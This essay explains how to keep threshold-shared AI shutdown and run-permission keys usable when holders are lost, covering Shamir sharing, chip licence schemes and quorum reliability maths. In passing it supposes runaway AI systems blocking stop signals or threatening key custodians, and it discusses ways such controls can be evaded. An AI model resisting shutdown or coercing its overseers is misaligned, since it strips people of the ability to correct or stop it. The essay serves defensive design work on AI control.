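# Keeping a shared shutdown capability usable when many key holders are lost

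## What a shared shutdown capability is and how it can be lost

A shared shutdown capability is the power to stop a machine, or override what it is doing, held jointly by several people or institutions so that none of them can use it alone. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed such arrangements for AI systems and for the chips that run them. The underlying mathematics dates from the 1970s, when cryptographers worked out how to divide a secret among several people. Dividing the power protects it against a thief or a rogue insider. But if enough holders die, lose their keys or drop out of contact, the rule that prevents one holder from acting alone can also prevent the remaining holders from acting together.

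The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the scholarly society behind the main conferences on cryptography, failed in this way in November 2025. Its members had voted from 17 October to 16 November to fill three director and four officer posts, according to Turner in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. They used Helios, a web-based system that encrypts each ballot and adds up the ballots without decrypting them. Decrypting the total required three private keys, one held by each of the three election committee members, who acted as trustees. One trustee lost their key, and the parts of the decryption that the other two uploaded were not enough. On 21 November, IACR (2025) told members that nobody could obtain or verify the result, voided the election and opened a new one that would run until 20 December. It added that in future any two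 of the three keys would be enough, and trustees would have a written procedure to follow.

The association said it required all three keys to prevent collusion, so that no two trustees could get together to read individual votes or settle the outcome. A news report, heise online's *WTF*, suggested that the cryptographers had thought collusion a much bigger danger than locking themselves out. That may be true, but the rule may instead have come from a limit in the software. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a podcast episode on the affair, the hosts remarked that Helios had no setting for two keys out of three, and Bernhard, who works on voting systems, recalled that other programmers had added one to their own copies. An auditor should ask whether anyone chose the threshold, because if nobody did, probably nobody weighed it against the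 chance of losing a key.

A learned society can hold its vote again with a month's delay, but people who need to stop a machine within hours can't wait that long.

### Holders, shares and quorums

A holder is a person, office or institution that has one share or one key of the shared capability. The share is the piece itself, usually a long number on a card or a device, and useless alone. The threshold, written t-of-n, is the rule that any t of the n holders, and no fewer, can act. A quorum is any set of holders large enough to meet the threshold. The IACR began with a 3-of-3 rule, under which the only quorum was the whole committee. A 2-of-3 rule allows four quorums: three different pairs, and all three trustees together. (Older papers use other words. Chaum, in *How to Keep a Secret Alive*, an early paper on replacing key holders, lists "shadows", "pieces" and "partial keys" as names for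 shares.)

Loss means that a holder cannot take part for any reason, including death, a lost key, cut communications, detention or refusal. Compromise means that an adversary can use a holder's share through theft, coercion or deception. If too many holders are lost, nobody can order a shutdown, and if too many are compromised, an adversary can order one. In a run-permission design, a machine runs only while a quorum keeps renewing its permission, so too many losses stop the machine instead of leaving it running with nobody able to stop it.

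### Why silence is hard to read

A key can be lost permanently, if its holder dies or the only disk storing it fails, or temporarily, if its holder is in surgery or disconnected by a cut cable. When a shutdown has to happen within the hour, a holder who is unavailable for that hour has the same effect as one who is permanently lost.

Refusal is different because the holder has a working key and declines to use it. Sometimes refusing is the holder's job, since a holder who could never refuse would add nothing to the safety of the arrangement. A designer therefore can't treat every refusal as a fault. Coercion can cause a loss, if a captor keeps a holder from signing, or a compromise, if the captor forces the holder to produce a valid signature.

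Other people can see whether a key holder's contribution arrives, but not why one is missing. The IACR pointed its members to the public Helios page for the election, which listed two trustees who had uploaded their decryption shares and one who had not. The page would have looked the same if the third trustee had been ill, been late or refused. Members know that a key was lost because the association told them, and there is no reason to doubt it.

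Chaum called a trustee "lost" only if the trustee would never take part again, which is a narrower sense than the one above. He called a trustee "missing" if the trustee was absent and nobody knew whether the absence was permanent. The same uncertainty arises with computers. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in a proof about computers that must reach agreement by exchanging messages, assumed that a message may take any length of time, that the computers have no synchronized clocks, and that they have no way to detect that a computer has died. Under those assumptions, one computer can't tell whether another has stopped or is just very slow. Clocks and deadlines help, since people can agree to treat a week without an answer as a loss, but the holder may still return on the eighth day. Human holders are also harder to judge than computers, because a person may lie about the reason for an absence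 and a captor can answer messages in a holder's name.

The other key holders may wrongly guess that a missing holder is gone for good and give that holder's share to a stand-in. If the holder then comes back, Chaum noted, the two can contribute only one share between them, so a group that counts people instead of shares may think it has a quorum when it is one share short.

Losses also make it easier for the remaining holders to block an order. Under a 3-of-5 rule, this takes three holders at first, but only one after two of the five have died. Chaum also worried that when a group has shrunk to a bare quorum or slightly more, its members may gain considerable power from being able to stay away.

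### How Shamir's scheme divides a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. This is because every group of five must face a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can, and there are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven.

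Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead of locks. To share a secret number under a t-of-n rule, a dealer picks a random polynomial of degree t − 1 (a straight line when t = 2) whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each holder its value at a different point. Any t of these values determine the polynomial, and therefore the secret, but t − 1 values do not.

Take a 2-of-3 rule and let the secret be 5. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. (The modulus must be a prime larger than both the secret and the number of holders.) The dealer picks a slope at random, say 3:

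f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17)

Holder 1 gets f(1) = 8, holder 2 gets f(2) = 11 and holder 3 gets f(3) = 14. If holder 2 disappears, holders 1 and 3 can combine their shares. The line rises by 6 between x = 1 and x = 3, so its slope is 3. Subtracting 3 from f(1) = 8 gives f(0) = 5. Either of the other pairs could also recover this value.

From their own share, holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8; if it were 1, the slope would be 7; and so on. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random from all 17, so holder 1 knows no more about the secret than someone without a share. The dealer has to allow a slope of zero, because otherwise holder 1 would know that the secret isn't 8. Real schemes use enormous primes, because a secret with only 17 possible values is easy to guess.

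This secrecy holds however powerful the opponent's computers are, which also makes loss permanent. If holders 2 and 3 are both permanently lost, the remaining share, 8, is consistent with every possible secret, so no amount of computing can recover the actual secret, 5.

### Three ways to build a threshold

The most direct way to use Shamir's scheme is to put the secret back together. In Shamir's own example, a company signs its cheques digitally, and each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the key. A signing device reads any three cards, computes the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir observed that nobody needs to protect the device against inspection, since it contains no secret. That is true between uses, but the device holds the whole key while it is working, so anyone who has tampered with it can keep a copy and never need a quorum again. This risk hardly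 matters for a stop code that works once and is then worthless, but it recurs at every renewal of a permission that holders must renew each month.

In a multisignature scheme, each holder has a complete signing key of their own, so there is no common secret to reconstruct. The machine stores the n matching public keys, which let it check signatures but not make them, and obeys an order once it has counted valid signatures from t different holders. Giving an order this way exposes no private key, but anyone who sees the order can work out which keys signed it, and an adversary who can link those keys to names knows whom to look for. The same record may help an auditor, since a signature made while its holder was under anaesthetic, for example, is good evidence that the key was stolen. The stored list also makes holders harder to replace, because each replacement means changing the list in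 every machine that carries it.

With a threshold signature, the holders have shares of a single key, as in Shamir's scheme, but nobody ever assembles the key. Each holder uses their share to compute a partial signature, and anyone can combine t of these into one ordinary signature, which the machine checks against one public key.

The toy example shows how this is possible. Holders 1 and 3 found the secret by drawing a line, but the same calculation works as a weighted sum of their shares. The value at zero is (3 × f(1) − f(3)) / 2, and dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, since 2 × 9 = 18 leaves 1. That gives a weight of 10 for holder 1 and 8 for holder 3. Sure enough, 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192, which leaves 5. The weights depend on which holders turned up, and not on what their shares are. In BLS, a signature scheme common on blockchains, signing an order means converting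 it into an element M of a certain mathematical group and raising M to the power of the secret key, here M⁵. If the group has 17 elements, exponents also count modulo 17. So holder 1 publishes M⁸, holder 3 publishes M¹⁴, and a clerk with no secrets at all computes

(M⁸)¹⁰ × (M¹⁴)⁸ = M¹⁹² = M⁵

Nobody has computed the 5 during this process, and with numbers of realistic size nobody could work out holder 1's share from M⁸. The finished signature is the same whichever quorum produced it, so an outsider can't tell from it who gave the order. Nor can an investigator, unless somebody kept the partial signatures.

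Helios applies a related idea to decryption. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira explain in *REACTIVE* that each trustee generates a separate key, and that the joint secret key is the sum of these keys, which nobody ever computes. They call this method more fragile than keeping one key in one place, because losing any trustee's key prevents the count. They also describe a simple repair for three trustees sitting round a table, in which each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees then have all three keys between them, but no single trustee does. This is the padlock solution again, which is still practical with three locks and two keys per trustee.

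Larger groups need a proper threshold scheme, and much of the difficulty is in setting it up. The holders have to create the joint key together over several rounds of messages, and Benaloh and colleagues think that even an expert might be uneasy about reviewing the code during this ceremony. In one protocol they examine, run with a 3-of-3 rule, two dishonest trustees can arrange for one of them to know the entire joint key and so be able to act alone. That trustee picks a secret, waits for the others to publish their contributions, and then publishes whatever contribution makes the joint key match the secret. The honest trustee's checks all pass, and the record looks normal.

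The usual fix is to make every trustee prove that they know the secret behind their own contribution. Simpler set-up protocols also help. Shoup (2025) presents one for threshold signing and decryption in groups of up to about 13, which he considers easy to implement. It can also be used for resharing, which means issuing new shares of the same secret to new holders without reassembling it.

### The trade-off between loss and compromise

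A t-of-n rule survives n − t losses and t − 1 compromises, and the two always sum to n − 1.

If using the capability takes t of n holders, it can tolerate n − t lost holders and t − 1 compromised ones, which add up to n − 1 whatever the threshold. Raising the threshold by one protects against one more compromised holder but tolerates one fewer loss, so the total can only be increased by adding holders.

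| Rule | Losses it survives | Compromises it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 |

The IACR's rule change moved it from the first row to the second. A reader commenting on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, correctly pointed out that if the aim was to prevent any two trustees from colluding, a 2-of-3 rule no longer does so. Another reader proposed a 3-of-5 rule, which would restore that protection and tolerate two lost keys. A 3-of-4 rule would have been enough to survive the single lost key, and collusion would still have required three trustees.

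Shamir favoured splitting the tolerance evenly between lost and exposed shares, with n = 2t − 1. He pointed out that such a scheme can lose t − 1 shares and still keep its secret if security breaches expose all but one of the rest. In a 3-of-5 scheme, if two shares are destroyed and an adversary copies two of the other three, the three surviving holders can still act, but the adversary can't. This works only if the holders whose shares were copied remain free to take part. A holder whose key is photographed by a burglar can still sign, but a kidnapped holder can't. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two deaths and two kidnappings leave one holder, who can't act alone. Anyone who fears coercion more than theft should therefore count a coerced holder as both a lost share and an exposed one.

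The columns count shares, and a holder may have several. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares and ordinary executives one each. With a threshold of three, the president could sign alone, so an adversary would need to compromise only the president. The counts also don't measure how likely any of this is, which depends on the holders and on what could affect several of them at once. Benaloh and colleagues observe that election trustees typically all run the same software, so a single flaw could compromise all of them.

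All of this concerns whether a quorum can give a valid order. So does operability, which is the probability that holders can assemble a quorum in the time available when they need the capability. A valid order may still have no effect if the link to the data centre is down, the operator ignores the order, or a copy of the system is running on hardware that never checks for orders. These failures occur in receiving or carrying out the order, so changing t or n cannot fix them. A dead link, for example, requires a second link.

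## Decide what the system does when no quorum can be reached

When the cryptologists' association lost a key, its ballots stayed encrypted, but a running system has no equivalent neutral state. Its designers have to choose in advance whether it keeps running or stops when too few key holders respond. They should make this choice before they set the number of holders and the quorum size, because it determines the effect of losing each holder.

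In a stop-command design, the machine runs until a quorum orders it to stop, so it keeps running if no quorum can be reached. In a run-permission design, the machine stops unless a quorum keeps authorizing it to run. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, like the handle on a train that applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

### What each lost holder costs

Suppose n holders share a stop command that any s of them can issue. The command still works after n − s losses, but after one more, nobody can stop the machine. If the holders instead share a run permission that any r of them can renew, then n − r + 1 losses leave too few to renew it, and the machine stops even if everyone wants it to continue. The same number of holders can stop it deliberately by withholding their signatures.

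| Threshold | Stop-command: holders needed to stop it | Stop-command: losses after which nobody can stop it | Run-permission: losses or refusals that stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 7, one broken key card makes a stop-command machine unstoppable, or shuts a run-permission machine down.

If the designer wants any two of the seven holders to be able to stop the machine, a stop command with s = 2 allows this and still works after five losses. A run permission with r = 6 also allows it, but then two holders who are in hospital at renewal time stop the machine just as two who refuse would. Lowering r to 2 makes an accidental stop much less likely, since it would take six losses. But a deliberate stop would then take six refusals, so any two holders who opposed the stop could keep the machine running. Under a run permission,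 a refusal and an absence have the same effect, so r determines both how easily the holders can stop the machine on purpose and how easily they can stop it by accident.

On these counts alone, the stop command looks better. The argument for a run permission is that it makes it harder for an adversary to keep the machine running against its holders' wishes. With a stop command, the adversary has to silence n − s + 1 holders or just block the order in transit, and cutting a cable may be enough for that. With a run permission, the adversary needs r valid signatures, which means stealing keys or forcing people to use them. However, a run permission makes it easier for an adversary to switch the machine off, because that requires only that n − r + 1 holders fall silent, while a stop command requires s signatures.

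Stop orders are also hard to carry out, even when nobody disputes who may give them. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the US could swiftly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. One problem is finding the hardware. Another is on-site backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events after they were disconnected from the grid. A run permission avoids some of these problems, because the people who want the machine to stop don't have to reach it.

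### Petrie's off-switch

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designs a run permission for the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, and each block would control some operation that the chip can't do without, such as routing data. A block works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the operation it controls is off.
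2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will almost certainly never produce again. The chip's owner would probably be the one to pass it on to the authorizer, who has the signing key.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, and adds a set amount to its allowance.
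5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block halts the operation.

The nonce stops an owner from using an old licence twice. It also stops the holders from signing a reserve of licences in case they later lose their quorum, since they can't sign for a number that the block hasn't generated yet. (Petrie also describes a block that uses a counter instead of random numbers. Its future nonces are predictable, so holders could sign a reserve for it, but then somebody could steal the reserve.)

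Because the allowance starts from zero whenever the chip powers on, a power cut erases any allowance left. If a storm cuts off the data center's electricity and also leaves the holders without a quorum, the chips won't restart when the electricity returns, even if they had three weeks of allowance remaining.

Petrie chose a dead man's switch because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block any stop signal, whereas an owner who blocks licences only disables their own chips. This argument is convincing when the owner is hostile. It matters less for a company that wants to stop its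 own runaway system, although a system that controlled its network connection might be able to block the signal itself.

Petrie also lists three ways the arrangements outside the chip could fail. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently, so he recommends encrypted backups in different places, along with secure storage devices and guarded buildings. An attacker who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, so he recommends a quorum of independent parties and separate keys for separate batches of chips. A network failure could keep licences from reaching the chips, so he recommends licences that last long enough (for example, days) to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device.

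Petrie suggests a quorum to guard against theft and backups to guard against deletion, but every backup is another copy that could be stolen. A 4-of-7 rule would give some protection against both. Petrie leaves open who the authorizing parties should be and mentions approval by several independent parties as future work, so his design doesn't specify a number of holders or a threshold.

Whoever chooses them should remember that the public key is part of the circuit. If too many shares disappear, no new committee can take over with a new key, and the chips are scrap once their allowance runs out. (Resharing can change the holders behind a fixed public key, but only while a quorum still exists.)

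To estimate the odds of a repeated nonce, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day. That makes two billion licences a day, too many for a committee to approve one at a time, so each holder would presumably run a server that signs automatically. But if a holder dies and the server keeps signing, the chips keep running until somebody intervenes, which defeats the purpose of a dead man's switch. To prevent this, each server should stop signing unless its holder confirms the permission in person at regular intervals. An auditor should check for that confirmation, because everything else in the design could work perfectly without it.

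### Permission from several institutions

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, avoids the two billion licences by letting one set of signatures serve every device. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggests fitting industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets the hardware run only if three international bodies all sign once a week, at least one of them with no military affiliation. Because the signatures aren't specific to a device, authorizing one machine would in practice authorize all the others.

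He would turn to this only if he became convinced that legal liability for AI harms wasn't enough. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical time. He argues that until then, merely having this ability would do developers little harm.

That last claim depends on three institutions never missing a week. With n = r = 3, a single silent body halts all the covered hardware. He may want this when the body is silent because it has seen something alarming. It is harder to defend when the body has lost its key, is in a budget dispute, or can't log in.

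Suppose that each body has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing any given weekly deadline, and that these failures are independent. They owe 156 signatures a year between them, so the chance of at least one missed deadline is

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 14%

Under a 2-of-3 rule, the hardware would stop only if two bodies missed the same week. The chance of this in a given year is about 0.016%, though real institutions would probably fail together more often. The drawback is that a worried body would have to persuade one other before it could stop the hardware. A committee that grants permission to run also needs a quorum at every renewal for as long as the hardware is useful, rather than only on the day it wants to act, as with a stop command.

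One way to reduce this burden is to make it easier to extend the current rules than to change them. Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor that can check what the chip is doing and block it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how a small set of states might jointly control the rules on such devices. All of the states, called approvers, must sign any new version of the rules. Each version expires after a set time, perhaps three months, and then the device locks. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a smaller number of them can extend the current one.

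If an extension needs signatures from two of three approvers, the devices keep working after the loss of one approver. But any two approvers can lock everyone's devices by refusing to sign, and Aarne and Petrie worry that they would use this power to make demands of the third. If one signature is enough, the devices lock only when all three approvers are missing, but any one approver can keep the old rules in force over the objections of the other two. For example, a state might publicly sign a strict new version while secretly signing an extension of the old one for some of its own data centers.

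Aarne and Petrie suggest several remedies, including having chips report which version they are running and keeping each approver's key in a device that won't sign two conflicting versions. Chip reporting leaves a gap because a state can claim that some of its chips were lost in transit, and Aarne and Petrie leave the details of the signing device to further research. They also consider accepting that any one state can halt everything, because AI development affects everyone and arguably needs the consent of all the major parties.

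I think of refusal as the cautious option, but it needn't be.

A state that can bypass the mechanism on its own chips gains by refusing to sign, because its chips keep running while everyone else's stop.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes an earlier version of the same idea, which it credits to Anthony Aguirre. Processors would need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep working. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. If the tokens expire soon after issue, the regulator can shut the project down by halting the supply. The paper compares this to dangerous bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, so that they die outside the laboratory. The tokens must expire because a project with a stockpile of permanent ones could keep running even if the regulator were absent or refused to issue more. Several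 holders could share the regulator's key, and the counts in the table would then apply to them.

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, does without the licence. The AI system would run under fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Any m of n custodians could together send it questions and get readable answers, using a program scrambled so that nobody sees the assembled key. The custodians would watch the traffic and, if the system behaved badly, destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible, which would take four shares under a 4-of-7 rule.

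Four fatal accidents would do the same, and nobody could undo it. There is also no grace period, because every question and answer has to pass through a quorum, which the proposal lists as a bottleneck. According to the proposal, more keys make the system more secure and fewer make it more usable. This is true of m, the number of keys required, but adding custodians without raising m makes the system both easier to use and easier to steal. Destroying a share achieves nothing if a copy survives, so custodians can't keep the kind of backups Petrie recommends unless they can be sure of destroying those too.

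One commenter objected that a physical switch for the server room, with a key for each of N people, would do nearly the same job, and that the weak part is the people, whom an AI system might win over or threaten. The author agreed that people are the most vulnerable part, but replied that the encryption makes a stolen copy of the system useless, and that nobody can threaten custodians without knowing who they are. The point about theft is good, because a switch in a server room can't stop a copy running elsewhere. Anonymity has a drawback, though, because custodians whom an adversary can't find may also be hard to trace if they go missing.

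### How long a licence should last

A longer licence gives the key holders more time to restore a lost quorum before the system stops, but it also lets the system keep running for longer after they decide to stop it.

How long the system keeps running after the holders lose their quorum depends on how often they renew its licence. If they wait until the last day to renew, they may lose their quorum just before the deadline and have almost no time left. If they instead renew at intervals of R, and each renewal resets the licence to its full length L, the system runs for between L − R and L after the quorum is lost. If the holders decide to stop the system by refusing to renew, they also wait between L − R and L.

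Take seven holders with a run threshold of 4, and an earthquake that cuts off four of them for ten days.

| Licence | Renewed | Runs on without renewal for | Unwanted outage in a ten-day absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | every 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 9 to 9½ days |
| 1 week | every day | 6 to 7 days | 3 to 4 days |
| 1 month (30 days) | every week | 23 to 30 days | none |

The one-month licence easily keeps the system running through the earthquake, but it would also leave a dangerous system running for more than three weeks after the holders had agreed to stop it.

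A licence should be shorter than the time in which the system could do unacceptable harm, and longer than the holders need to restore a quorum. If replacing dead holders takes three weeks and the system could do serious damage in two days, no length satisfies both conditions, and the designer has to change something else.

The proposals differ on length partly because they guard against different delays. Petrie's "days" are enough to repair a network connection, but probably not to replace a dead holder. Aarne and Petrie's three months give states time to negotiate, but would be far too long for halting a training run that had started to go wrong. They expect the first versions to need shorter lifetimes, perhaps a month, so that everyone installs bug fixes quickly. Lifetimes could lengthen as the software becomes more stable, and shorten again if AI develops so fast that the rules need frequent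 changes.

A designer can escape some of the trade-off by adding a stop command to a run permission. Suppose that the seven holders have a one-month licence with r = 4, and that any two of them can also cancel it immediately. If four die, the remaining three can't renew, but they can still order a stop at any time before the licence runs out. If somebody blocks the order, the system stops within the month anyway. The cost is that two compromised holders can cause a shutdown. (How many it should take to start the system again is a separate threshold.)

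An auditor also needs to check what the licence measures. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say a licence could cover either a fixed amount of computation or a fixed period of clock time. Petrie's allowance counts operations, so a week's allowance would last four weeks on a chip running at a quarter of its normal speed. New licences also add to the allowance instead of resetting it, so two renewals in quick succession could leave a chip with twice the intended buffer. The auditor should ask for the longest time a chip could keep doing useful work after its last renewal.

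### When the stop itself does harm

The case for stopping by default is strongest when only the key holders monitor the system. If most of them are lost, there may be no one left to notice that the system is misbehaving, and the cause of their loss may be connected with the system. A stop can also usually be reversed if the keys survive, while the damage from a runaway system may be permanent.

But people come to depend on these systems. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that losing a model could disrupt business operations overnight, and that a kill switch triggered too aggressively or without clear standards could do economic harm. According to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026), the close connections between power grids, financial systems and other infrastructure also complicate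 any abrupt shutdown. A default stop can be worse than the ordered stop Barlet describes, because it may come during the same disaster that made the key holders unreachable, when hospitals and grid operators most need their software.

A narrower stop would do less harm, but only if the designers have prepared for it. In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models, Mythos and Fable. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that the company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it had to disable the models for everyone.

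The stop could apply only to development. Aarne and Petrie suggest that research chips could need the approvers' continuing consent, while chips that serve users fall back on a basic set of rules that prevents their use for research. Losing the quorum would then halt work on new models without switching off existing ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that begin a training run only after all parties have approved it. If approval is needed only at the start, a missing party blocks the next run but doesn't interrupt the current one.

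Another option is to slow the system down before stopping it. One option in the same proposal is chips whose performance degrades when approval lapses, and Tegmark and Omohundro's token supply could shrink gradually. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, covers throttling and suspension as well as shutdown. A system might run at full speed for a week after its last renewal, run at half speed for another week, and then stop. Users would get a warning, and the holders would get more time to reassemble. An adversary would also get more time, so gradual reduction works much better when holders are lost than in an emergency. It also does little for services that need immediate answers. A hospital, for example, may have no use for a system that responds too late.

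The most permissive option is to exempt some uses entirely. Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset" that a chip reverts to when its licence lapses. It would allow anything on a small enough cluster of chips, and could also allow particular tasks that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. Most chips that run finished models might then never need a licence. But Petrie and colleagues admit that nobody could reliably correct mistakes in the baseline later, and that a model's dangers may become apparent only long after it is approved.

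A more basic problem is that the system the holders want to stop may be a finished model, and withholding a licence won't affect it if it is on the exempt list. Buterin objects to exemptions for a different reason, which is that governments would use them for their militaries. He protects ordinary users by leaving consumer hardware out of the scheme, but this doesn't help a hospital whose software runs in an industrial data center.

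One compromise is to give essential services longer licences instead of permanent exemptions. Research chips might need renewal every week and a hospital's diagnostic software every three months, with a stop command available for both. The holders could then be out of contact for two months without shutting down the hospital, and no use would be permanently beyond their control. But the chips would have to distinguish between tasks, and Petrie lists licences for specific models or tasks as future work. Until such licences exist, a lapsed licence stops the hospital's software along with everything else on the same chips.

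## Choose the number of holders and the thresholds

A 3-of-5 rule and a 5-of-7 rule both keep working after two losses, but a third loss is more likely among seven holders than among five. To compare the rules, a designer has to estimate how likely each holder is to be lost or compromised, then use those estimates to calculate the risk for the group.

### From individual risks to group risks

Suppose that when the holders need to act, each has a probability q of being lost, and that one loss makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that exactly j of the n holders are available is C(n, j) (1 − q)ʲ qⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Adding up the cases in which there is a quorum gives

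operability = the sum of C(n, j) (1 − q)ʲ qⁿ⁻ʲ over j = t, …, n

*STK3405*, University of Oslo lecture notes by Huseby and Dahl, derives this formula for any machine that works as long as at least k of its n parts do. For a 3-of-5 rule with q = 0.1, the terms for five, four and three available holders are 0.590, 0.328 and 0.073, which add up to 0.991.

An adversary needs t shares too. If each share has an independent probability c of being compromised, then

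misuse = the sum of C(n, j) cʲ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ over j = t, …, n

The table uses q = 0.1 and c = 0.05.

| Rule | Operability | Chance of having no quorum | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0.729 | 27.1% | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) |
| 2-of-3 | 0.972 | 2.8% | 0.725% (1 in 138) |
| 3-of-5 | 0.991 | 0.86% | 0.116% (1 in 863) |
| 5-of-7 | 0.974 | 2.6% | 0.0006% (1 in 166,000) |

On these figures, the cryptologists' change from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 made a failed count about ten times less likely and misuse 58 times more likely. A 3-of-5 rule is better than 2-of-3 in every column. A 5-of-7 rule is about as likely to work as 2-of-3, and misuse is about 1,200 times less likely.

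Going from 3-of-5 to 3-of-7 cuts the chance of having no quorum from 0.86% to 0.02%, but raises the chance of misuse from 0.12% to 0.38%.

The value of c should be the chance that a share is compromised at any point while its set of shares remains valid, because an adversary can steal one share in March and another in October. A holder, by contrast, only has to be available when the group acts. If each share has a 1% chance of being compromised in any year, c is 0.01 after one year and about 0.096 after ten. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance of misuse then rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 130.

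Holders also differ. Amir and Wool, in *Evaluating Quorum Systems over the Internet*, recorded the crashes of 14 computers for 191 days and found that one was down 1.25% of the time and another 36%. People probably vary at least as much. Huseby and Dahl's notes give a way to handle this. Write a small polynomial for each holder, with the chance of loss as the constant and the chance of being available in front of y, and multiply the polynomials together. For three holders with loss probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4,

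(0.05 + 0.95y)(0.1 + 0.9y)(0.4 + 0.6y) = 0.002 + 0.059y + 0.426y² + 0.513y³

The number in front of y² is the chance that exactly two holders are available, 0.426. Adding the chance that all three are available, 0.513, gives a 2-of-3 rule an operability of 0.939. The simple formula with the average loss probability gives 0.911. Barlow and Heidtmann published an algorithm of this kind in 1984, and Pham and Upadhyaya (1988) showed that it needs fewer multiplications than two later algorithms. A spreadsheet is fast enough for a dozen holders.

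All these figures assume that holders are lost independently. Torrado (2026), in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*, treats the independent case as a baseline from which dependence can raise or lower reliability. If the only risk were a single event that removed every holder with probability 0.1, every rule in the table would have an operability of 0.9, which is higher than the independent figure for 3-of-3 and much lower than the one for 3-of-5.

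### When more holders help

Whether fifty holders are safer than five depends on how the chance of losing any one holder compares with the share of holders the rule can spare. A 3-of-5 rule and a 30-of-50 rule both need 60% of their holders, so both can spare 40%.

| Chance that each holder is lost | Operability of 3-of-5 | Operability of 30-of-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.837 | 0.952 |
| 0.35 | 0.765 | 0.814 |
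| 0.40 | 0.683 | 0.561 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.101 |

In a large group, the proportion of holders who are available is usually close to 1 − q. Such a group therefore almost always has a quorum if 1 − q is above t/n and almost never has one if it is below. The tipping point is q = 1 − t/n, which is 0.4 here. The proportion varies more in a group of five than in a group of fifty, so the smaller group is more likely to lack a quorum when q is low and more likely to have one when q is high.

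The tipping point becomes exact only as the group grows. The two rules perform equally well at about q = 0.37, and at q = 0.4 the small group already does better. A designer choosing between two particular rules should calculate how each performs instead of relying on the tipping point.

*Quorum Availability* (Brooker, 2021) describes the same effect in groups of database servers that need a majority to work. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, found it counterintuitive that smaller groups do better when most machines fail, and he credits a reader, JP Longmore, with this explanation. Suppose two servers are removed from a group. If one was working and the other had failed, removing them doesn't affect whether the group has a majority. If both were in the same state, and each server is more likely than not to have failed, then both had probably failed, so removing them makes it easier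 for the rest to form a majority.

A loss probability, q, of 0.4 may be realistic because refusal counts as loss. In a dispute over whether an AI system has become dangerous, half the holders might sincerely decline to stop it. The value of q should reflect conditions in an emergency, when it could be far higher than the rate at which holders miss routine drills.

Large groups do have an advantage if the threshold fraction is low enough. Under a 15-of-50 rule, operability is still 0.999 when half the holders are expected to disappear, and the chance of misuse at c = 0.05 is about 1 in 78 million. This is because misuse also has a tipping point, at c = t/n. Whenever t/n lies between c and 1 − q, enlarging the group while keeping t/n fixed eventually makes both kinds of failure as rare as the designer likes.

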